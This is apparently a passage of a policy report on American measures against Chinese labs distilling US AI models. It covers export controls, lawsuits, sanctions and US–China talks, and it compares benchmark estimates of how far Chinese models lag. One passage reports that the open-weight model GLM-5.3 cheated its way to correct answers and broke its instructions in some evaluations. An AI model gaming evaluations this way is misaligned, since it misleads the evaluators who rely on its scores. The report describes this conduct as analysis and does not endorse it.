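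Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Some Chinese labs physically carried their training data to clusters in South-East Asia, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. This was a large gap in the chip controls, because only files crossed the border.

Despite these leaks, chip controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese labs. According to the contracts attributed to Moonshot, it rents computing power at far above the American price, and it expects slower releases if it loses its overseas chips. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis which estimated that America had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Part of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend more on data centres.

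The November rule on remote access is meant to make rented chips traceable. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review. If the data centre won't provide this information, the government presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

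It is too early to know how well this will work, because existing operators have until February to get permission. One early sign is that Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300 chip also fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to US$7.19 an hour, according to figures in The Business Times. The price drop is weak evidence, because rental prices fall for other reasons too.

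The controls will matter less if Chinese chips become good enough. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough training capacity. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other developers do, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Triolo expects 2027 to be a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs close to the performance of leading Western developers.

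### Suing or prosecuting copiers

No general US law forbids distillation, so an American company that wants to sue over it must rely on laws written for other purposes.

A model provider can sue for breach of its terms of service. But a contract binds only the customer who accepted it, who may be a reseller using a stolen identity. Even if the provider proves a breach, it has to show how much the copying cost it, then collect the money from a company whose assets may all be in China. American courts are also wary of contracts that try to control copying the way copyright law does. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts, partly because federal copyright law overrode X's attempt to control the copying of its users' posts. A court could apply similar reasoning to a model's answers, although, unlike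 the posts, they are not public.

Copyright is poorly suited to stopping a lab from training on another model's answers. A federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, so an answer written entirely by a model probably has no copyright. Even if it does, the provider may not own it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their rights in outputs to the customer. A student model also mostly learns patterns from the answers without reproducing them. To win, an American lab would have to argue that training on somebody else's text without permission is infringement, which it denies when authors sue it. In June 2025, a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, although he did not excuse its downloading of pirated copies.

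Trade-secret law fits stolen weights, internal code and private datasets well, because the owner keeps them confidential and a thief has to break in or betray the owner's trust to get them. A model's outputs are harder to protect, because a company can't easily claim an answer is secret after selling it to millions of customers, and US law expressly allows reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it).

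There are two good replies to this. First, the law does not allow people to get secrets through misrepresentation, and false accounts are misrepresentation. Second, an appeals court held in Compulife Software v. Newman (2020) that using a bot to take a huge number of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could make the same argument about 151 million exchanges. Its case would be strongest for reasoning that it hides, so the technical defences also help the legal claim. Still, whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets is a novel question, according to Just Security. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the American agencies' September advisory described the campaigns as trade-secret theft, but an advisory does not settle how a court would rule.

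Computer-misuse law may be the best fit for the campaigns that Anthropic describes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and using a stolen access key is a clear example. The act is less useful against someone who opens an account honestly and then breaks the terms. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person who is allowed to access information does not violate the act by using it for a forbidden purpose. The agencies claim that some labs bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. That might or might not violate the act, depending on whose names were on the accounts.

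The act punishes the way a copier gained access and does not cover training. Prosecutors would also struggle to arrest suspects, since most are presumably in China. They have a better chance against resellers with staff, bank accounts or servers in the United States or an allied country.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, urged Congress in May 2025 to criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service, Just Security reports. Such a law would remove most doubts about which statute applies, but it would let companies decide what counts as a crime by editing their terms. It would also not make defendants in China any easier to reach.

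### Rules on datasets and finished models

The Justice Department has a rule on sending American data to China, but it protects people's privacy and was not written to address AI training. The rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025. It prohibits or restricts deals that would give China and several other countries access to government-related data or to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans. The threshold for "bulk" is more than 100 people for genetic data, more than 1,000 for biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints, and more than 10,000 for health or financial data.

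Most of the data that Chinese labs want contains nothing of this kind. A set of programming tasks with automatic tests may be worth millions of dollars to a lab, but it contains no fingerprints or medical records, so an American company can lawfully sell it to Alibaba. The rule could cover a dataset of doctors' notes, or some of the interview videos that Mercor holds, if a company tried to sell them. It would not have prevented the Mercor breach, because hackers stole that data. A government that wanted to stop sales of expert training data would need a rule based on what the data can teach a model, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

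The United States came closest to controlling weights with the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. It required a licence to send most countries the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K3's pretraining used less than a tenth of that many operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, since a licence is pointless for a file anyone can download. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

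Even if the weights control had been in force, it would have done little about theft and distillation, the routes that matter most here. It would have applied when a company knowingly moved its own weights, for example to a foreign data centre, and could have let the government demand better security there. A thief would have ignored it, and it would not have covered distillation, because a customer who collects a model's answers never receives the weights.

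In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them by the end of the month. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) argues that these controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. The government can therefore close off a model to everyone, but it has not found a way to let hundreds of millions of people read the answers while keeping a few hundred engineers from training on them.

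The November rule covers some intermediaries that provide models to Chinese companies, but it doesn't fill this gap because its threshold is based on computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. By the earlier estimate, fewer than 80 could have generated all the answers that Alibaba allegedly collected over three months.

### Blacklists and sanctions

A government can also punish a company after it takes data, instead of trying to control the data itself. If the penalty is severe enough, the government doesn't need to intercept the transfer, which is the hardest part of controlling files.

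The Entity List is the easiest tool to use because officials do not have to prove a case in court. They need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy. A listing could severely restrict Moonshot's access to American chips, software and cloud services, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*.

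Zhipu's record suggests that a listing does not stop copying. The Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, by Anthropic's account, Zhipu was still collecting millions of Claude's answers. It has also kept releasing models, most recently GLM-5.4. A listed company has little more to lose from the list, so the threat of listing probably works better on companies not yet listed. Some listed companies can also avoid the restrictions. Kharon, a risk intelligence company cited by Just Security, found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones would have closed this gap, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

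Just Security therefore proposes escalating in steps. The Commerce Department would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The president would then declare the theft of AI capabilities a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That would let him forbid American cloud companies from supplying these labs with computing power for training, and freeze the assets of executives, engineers and resellers involved in the campaigns. If the labs continued, he would impose full sanctions on them and threaten foreign cloud companies that still served them. At each step, the government would say what a lab had to do to get the measures lifted.

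This could hurt Alibaba more than most, because it has American investors and operations in the United States. Anthropic made that point in its June letter to senators. A start-up with no American assets and many domestic customers has less to fear.

The emergency powers act exempts "information or informational materials", which limits the president's power to restrict the flow of text. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the government's attempt to ban TikTok. A president can probably freeze a lab's bank account under the act, but would have much more trouble forbidding Americans to publish a dataset that the lab might download.

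Courts can also overturn other designations. Alibaba challenged its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military. In late October a federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked some of the restrictions, according to Global Times, citing Reuters. A government that wants to punish copying will need evidence that stands up in court, and most of that evidence is in the logs of the companies that say they were copied.

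### Threats and negotiations in 2026

By December 2026, the US government had repeatedly accused Chinese labs of copying but had punished them mainly over chips. In April, the White House science office accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation. It promised to share information with American companies, help develop good defensive practices and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the office promised only to explore accountability measures.

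In June, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the dispute. Michael Kratsios of the White House alleged that the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models and switched between access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original architectural changes. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry responded the following Monday, accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism" and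 threatening to take all necessary measures, TechCentral reports.

The private talks in Chengdu that month were calmer. They left open the possibility of an agreement on the use of false accounts and stolen credentials, though neither government has announced one. Both could condemn these practices without agreeing on whether distillation itself is fair.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no blacklisting over distillation had followed by mid-October. The November listings were about chips. Zhou describes an American response that combines providers' technical defences, limits on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open-weight models.

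Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, have jointly proposed legislation aimed at the copying of American models. Other bills concern hardware. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would bring rented computing power under export-control law, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Hardware is easier to legislate because lawmakers can specify exactly which chips they mean.

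Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US government announced the rule on remote access. They had agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that after the November meeting, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders also agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, and that he thought this would not affect the two countries' competition. The announced results included no agreement on distillation and no relaxation of the chip rules.

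The truce between the United States and China limits what either will do. It runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, and that its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Beijing can retaliate against American industry by restricting these minerals and rare earths. The US administration risked retaliation over remote access to chips, but it has not yet done so over copied answers.

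### Arguments about what to control

People who want to control access as well as chips argue that a lab currently faces almost no penalty for copying. It risks losing some accounts, which a reseller replaces within hours. Just Security argues that technical defences cannot change this, because they do not punish anyone. It adds that copying undercuts the purpose of the chip controls, and points to dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

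The military argument for punishing DeepSeek is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and the Chinese army can keep using them whatever happens to the company. The argument about costs is stronger. A government could raise those costs by requiring companies that sell access to models to check their customers' ownership, as the November rule does for exporters and data centres.

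Uren doubts that such measures would do much, because copying is a by-product of a much larger grey market. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China want Claude, and resellers charge them 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers keep prices low by using free trial credits, splitting subscriptions, sometimes substituting a cheaper model, and selling customers' transcripts to model developers. When a provider demands a live identity check, some agents travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass it. If new penalties tripled the resellers' prices, customers would still pay only 30% to 90% of the official price, so many would probably keep buying. Penalizing the labs that buy transcripts might do more, since it would remove one of the resellers' sources of income.

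If copying can't be stopped, Washington could focus on chips and accept that selling AI will leak some knowledge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation have a nearer-term effect because they disrupt the post-training behind intermediate releases. Limits on remote computing, he said, would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Another argument for focusing on chips is that labs keep needing them to train new models and serve users, so a control that starts late still has an effect.

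The main objection to strict chip controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. Trump raised it himself in November, when he said that he wanted China to get only older chips and would be content to sell it none, but added that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to build up their own chip industry, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Strict controls give Chinese buyers a reason to accept worse domestic chips, and their orders pay for the development of better ones. The controls therefore delay China, but nobody knows for how long. Chip controls alone also don't stop a lab that already has a few hundred chips from training on copied answers.

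Another approach is to accept copying and compete on speed. A copier can start only after a provider has released a model, so the leader stays ahead as long as it keeps improving. This approach avoids burdening honest customers with identity checks and does not provoke Beijing. Bessent has called the American labs' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Supporting American open-weight models is part of the same approach, because it would give users a reason not to choose Chinese ones.

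A leading lab uses revenue to fund its rapid development. If a copier can offer most of a new model's abilities at a much lower price within months, the leader has less time to recover what it spent. That is why Anthropic complained in its letter that copying turns American investment into a subsidy for competitors. The leader also has an incentive to shorten its safety tests, and the public bears some of the resulting risk. A company could protect its lead by keeping its best model private for longer, but its customers would have to wait for it.

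Opponents of the restrictions see them as protectionism. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that the United States was hyping distillation in a "deliberate attack" on China's progress, CNN reported in September. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted by Global Times, said of the November listings that Washington increasingly acts on presumed risks rather than proven violations, so a company can face restrictions merely for belonging to a particular business network. Global Times has an obvious interest in this argument, but the listing of Apex did cite a risk and no specific violation. Because the Entity List allows this, the government can act quickly, but it can also easily misuse the list.

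American companies also benefit commercially when their government keeps competitors out, and they wrote the terms of service that those competitors allegedly broke. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" after its February accusations. Just Security replies that authors can sue American labs in American courts, where nobody can easily sue a Chinese lab, and that the government's security interest does not depend on whether Anthropic behaved well. This reply justifies action against real military risks, but it is less convincing as a reason to protect a company's sales.

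A broad ban would also harm research. The s1 project at American universities, the WildChat collection of conversations and much published work on distillation depend on the outputs of commercial models. Lawmakers could exempt small projects by setting a threshold, perhaps 100,000 exchanges a year. That would exempt the 1,000 traces that s1 used and the 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers collected, while still covering every campaign for which Anthropic has published a count. But a lab that chose its questions well could learn a great deal while staying under the limit, and a lab using several resellers could make 10 million exchanges look like 100 small projects. A rule against false identities and stolen credentials would avoid much of this difficulty, because honest researchers need neither.

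## How far behind Chinese models are, and how much copying explains

Sanctions on copying make more sense if copying is what keeps Chinese models close to American ones. Estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from about two months to nine months, and people disagree even more about what narrowed the gap. Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing the two countries, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models and American companies make the strongest closed ones.

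### The lag on general tests

Researchers usually measure a model's capability lag by finding the earliest leading model that scored as high and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It also found that since 2023, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

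Epoch's scores can also support a lag longer than four months. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by that comparison K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores are too uncertain to distinguish between lags that differ by only a month or two. Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

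The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ))

CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

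CAISI (2026) later judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time but still behind the best American models.

### The lag on hacking tests

Government evaluators have looked most closely at hacking, because the gap there is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test.

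AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, where one attack takes dozens of steps. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

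The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI found in its tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks, and says its findings don't support conclusions about other skills. It also warns that two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and that open-weight models might not repeat those jumps as quickly.

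Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not repeat them in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 faults in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. (The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get that performance.)

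Z.AI's GLM-5.3 came out only a few weeks later and did much better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic write that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months earlier. The paper does not claim that the two models are equal, and Anthropic has reasons to present a freely downloadable Chinese model as dangerous. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3, using a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking.

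GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its ability, because a model that gets the right answer by cheating may not be able to do the task when it can't cheat. The security company Irregular found that the model broke its instructions in some evaluations, though it completed multi-stage attacks in others, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

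### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful case because several evaluators tested it. One is Artificial Analysis, a company whose Intelligence Index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts scores on that index into a lag in months.

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | American model with a similar score | Lag |
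|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks, according to CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, according to yaroslavvb | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | none (V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

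Much of the difference comes from whether the developer could have seen the tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of doctoral-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On ARC-AGI-2, a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

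The measured gap also depends on the subject. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on three sets of competition maths problems, but every leading model now scores above 90% on those sets, so they no longer distinguish good models from better ones. An index that includes many such tests will make the gap look small.

Developers have good reasons to train for public benchmarks. Z.AI is a listed company, and CAISI reports that its market value rose from US$7 billion in January 2026 to US$65 billion in July. Nathan Lambert argues that benchmark scores directly affect Z.AI's share price and its ability to raise money. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), he writes that Z.AI probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, but that many labs buy training data for whichever tests they are behind on. He thinks Z.AI's reported scores are real, and that GLM-5.3 is probably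 a narrower model than its American rivals.

Moonshot's results depend just as much on who chose the tests and what they measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in website design tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, the two governments' evaluators found it far behind on hacking.

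Measuring from release dates also makes Chinese labs look closer to American ones than they are. Lambert says that American companies typically test a finished model for months before they sell it, while Z.AI probably needs days. Suppose an American lab holds a finished model for three months and a Chinese lab holds one for a week. If the Chinese model is released four months after the American one, it was finished almost seven months after it.

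### How a new set of tests widened the gap

Artificial Analysis has changed its index several times, and the gap has changed with it. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind the leader, GPT-5.5, at the end of April 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within 3 points of Claude Fable 5.

On 28 October, Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, which for the first time gives 60% of the weight to private questions or hidden answers. It also counts practical work by agents more heavily. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old tests and 12 points behind on the new ones, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. But Moonshot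 had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best model available to download scored 32.

By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18, but 9 of the 15 added points came from changes to the tests. The other 6 came mostly from a better American model, which had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

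Chinese models do well on some unfamiliar tests but trail on others. K3.1 Pro led all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, with 67%. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real software projects, whose maintainers judge whether they would accept each change. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

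Estimates of the gap can look badly wrong within a few months. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on how long a task each could complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, by Mozilla's calculation, the length of task open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about eleven months, but the November scores suggest the opposite. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer called Mozilla's report partly advocacy.

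Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months if defences against distillation hold back Chinese labs further, but this is a guess, and it gives no method for it. It also says that an Epoch report found a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. That is probably Barry's figure, which covers only hacking.

Together, the measurements put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind for most of 2026, with the lower figures coming from public benchmarks. It is hard to tell from one new index and one new American model whether the gap has really widened since October.

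### Two accounts of the narrowing

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed in on American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to The Straits Times. None of the three estimated how much distillation contributed. The official's government was considering sanctions, and the other two may have wanted to protect the companies they know.

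Independent writers disagree as well. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that it would be very surprising if Z.AI had not distilled GLM-5.2 heavily from Claude Opus. It adds that distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on rarer tasks, so benchmarks understate the gap. GLM-5.2 fitted that pattern, scoring worse on tests that were harder to train for.

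The pattern is real, but copying is not the only possible explanation. A lab that wrote or bought its own training data for popular benchmarks would produce the same pattern without collecting any answers from Claude.

Lambert thinks distillation is not the major factor. His main example is GLM-5.3, which has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and owes its higher scores entirely to post-training. Z.AI says it used more practice environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. Lambert argues that nobody can simply distil the environments, the systems that run them at scale, or the methods for combining them. He also points to Z.AI's close ties to Tsinghua University and to American data companies that sell Chinese labs many of the same environments that American labs use.

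Lambert wrote this in August. In September, Anthropic alleged that Zhipu (Z.AI) had used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests. If that is true, a lab can get part of an environment from a rival's model after all, though it still has to run the training itself. Lambert accepts that Chinese labs could make good use of recently published methods for extracting hidden reasoning, but he disagrees with the US official about how much copying contributed.

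Some of Lambert's explanations are more about the measured gap than about how capable the models are. Releasing sooner or concentrating on a few popular skills makes a lab look closer to the frontier without improving its model. But he may be right that these models are also good. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

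### Comparing dates

If copying narrowed the gap, the gap should have shrunk after copying began. SCSP read the gap between the best American and Chinese models off a chart of Epoch's index. It was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The index later places Kimi K3 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

Most of the narrowing therefore came before 2025. According to the American agencies' advisory, the copying it describes began in late 2024 at the earliest. The gap grew during 2025, when the agencies say several labs were already copying. This is evidence against distillation as the main cause over the whole period, but it is not decisive, because nobody measured copying in 2023 and 2024, when it was easy to collect answers from ChatGPT.

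Release dates can also limit how much a lab could have gained from distilling a particular model. The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, US export controls made it unavailable to everyone for part of that month, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most. It could have fine-tuned K3 on Fable 5's answers in that time, since fine-tuning on a large collection of answers would take about a week on 750 H100s, by the earlier estimate. But six weeks was too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so K3's base must have come from elsewhere. Older Claude models could still have contributed to that base.

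GLM-5.3 fits the copying theory better. Anthropic counted Zhipu's exchanges over 17 days in June and July, and Zhipu released a much improved model in August after doing only post-training, the stage where copied answers help most. But the dates fit Zhipu's explanation equally well, and Chinese labs release models so often that almost any campaign will come shortly before a release.

### Looking for resemblance

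A student model tends to pick up its teacher's habits, including its mistakes, so an investigator could check whether two models fail in the same way. Suppose both get the same 300 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If the models picked among the wrong options independently at random, they would agree on about 100 questions. Agreement on 180 would be very unlikely by chance.

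The resemblance could still have an innocent cause. Some wrong options are plausible enough that any model might choose them, and both companies may have trained on the same web pages or bought the same data. The investigator would have to show that the Chinese model resembles Claude more than other models of similar ability do. That would be evidence that the model was trained on Claude's text, but it wouldn't establish who collected the text. Nor would it establish how much the text improved the model's abilities, because a model can copy a distinctive way of writing from very few examples.

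The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* discusses K3's weakness at hacking, which copying might explain. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced hacking help, so a lab that collected Claude's answers would get few examples of it. A model trained on those answers might match Claude on general tests but fall far behind on hacking, as K3 did.

However, Moonshot may simply have spent its effort on other skills. GLM-5.3 also complicates the argument. It was strong at hacking, and Anthropic attributes some of this to copying too, since it says Zhipu collected solutions to security exercises from another American company. If weak and strong hacking scores can both be signs of copying, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether a lab copied.

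### Comparing volume with results

The labs that collected the most copied data do not so far have the best models, which suggests that such data is not decisive. In February, Anthropic attributed about 87 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek. By June, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tied at 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, 7 points behind GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. In April, Xiaomi's best model tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for first place among open-weight models, although Anthropic attributes far fewer exchanges to Xiaomi than to Moonshot. Alibaba has by far the highest count but does not have the best Chinese model, and users seem to have received its new Qwen 4 less well, according to Tom's Hardware.

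The comparison is crude because Anthropic's counts leave out anything DeepSeek collected from OpenAI, and the labs' models differ in size. It also covers only about half a dozen companies, so even a strong relationship would be hard to see. Still, the figures make it unlikely that a lab can reach the top of the rankings through the volume of copied data alone.

### Counting engineering advances

Chinese labs have published plenty of work that could explain part of their progress. Moonshot claims that K3's training is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. For GLM-5, Z.AI adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which saves computation on long inputs by processing only the most relevant parts. Z.AI also built new training software that let it fit in more rounds of reinforcement learning, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Chinese labs can therefore catch up partly by learning from one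 another, with no American model involved.

This evidence is one-sided because a lab gains prestige by publishing a new design but would only invite trouble by listing the Claude answers it trained on. Efficiency figures also measure how much computing power a design saves, not how many points it adds to a benchmark score. American labs can use the published methods too.

A lab could measure how much copying helped one of its own models by training the same base model twice, once with outputs from American models and once without, and comparing the results. Outsiders could run a smaller version of this experiment on an open-weight base model, but they would have to guess what data the lab had collected. A company accused of copying has little reason to publish its own results, whatever they are.

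### The delays of late 2026

Since September, American providers have made copying harder, and since November the US government has made it harder to rent chips abroad. If one of these changes mattered far more than the other, it might eventually show in Chinese release schedules.

The first reports concern Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which missed its planned November release. An anonymous source partly blamed safeguards against distillation, The Business Times reported. The source said Z.AI had then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the chip rule threatened to delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

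On this account, the safeguards and any other early problems delayed Z.AI by at most two months, and the chip rule could delay it by another three or more. The first delay probably had little to do with the chip rule, because the Commerce Department announced the rule only in mid-November and gave existing data centres until February to comply. So the report is some evidence that a shortage of copied data can slow a Chinese lab even before it loses chips.

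But GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the model behind GLM-5.3, and large training runs often take longer than planned. The source did not say how much of the delay the safeguards caused.

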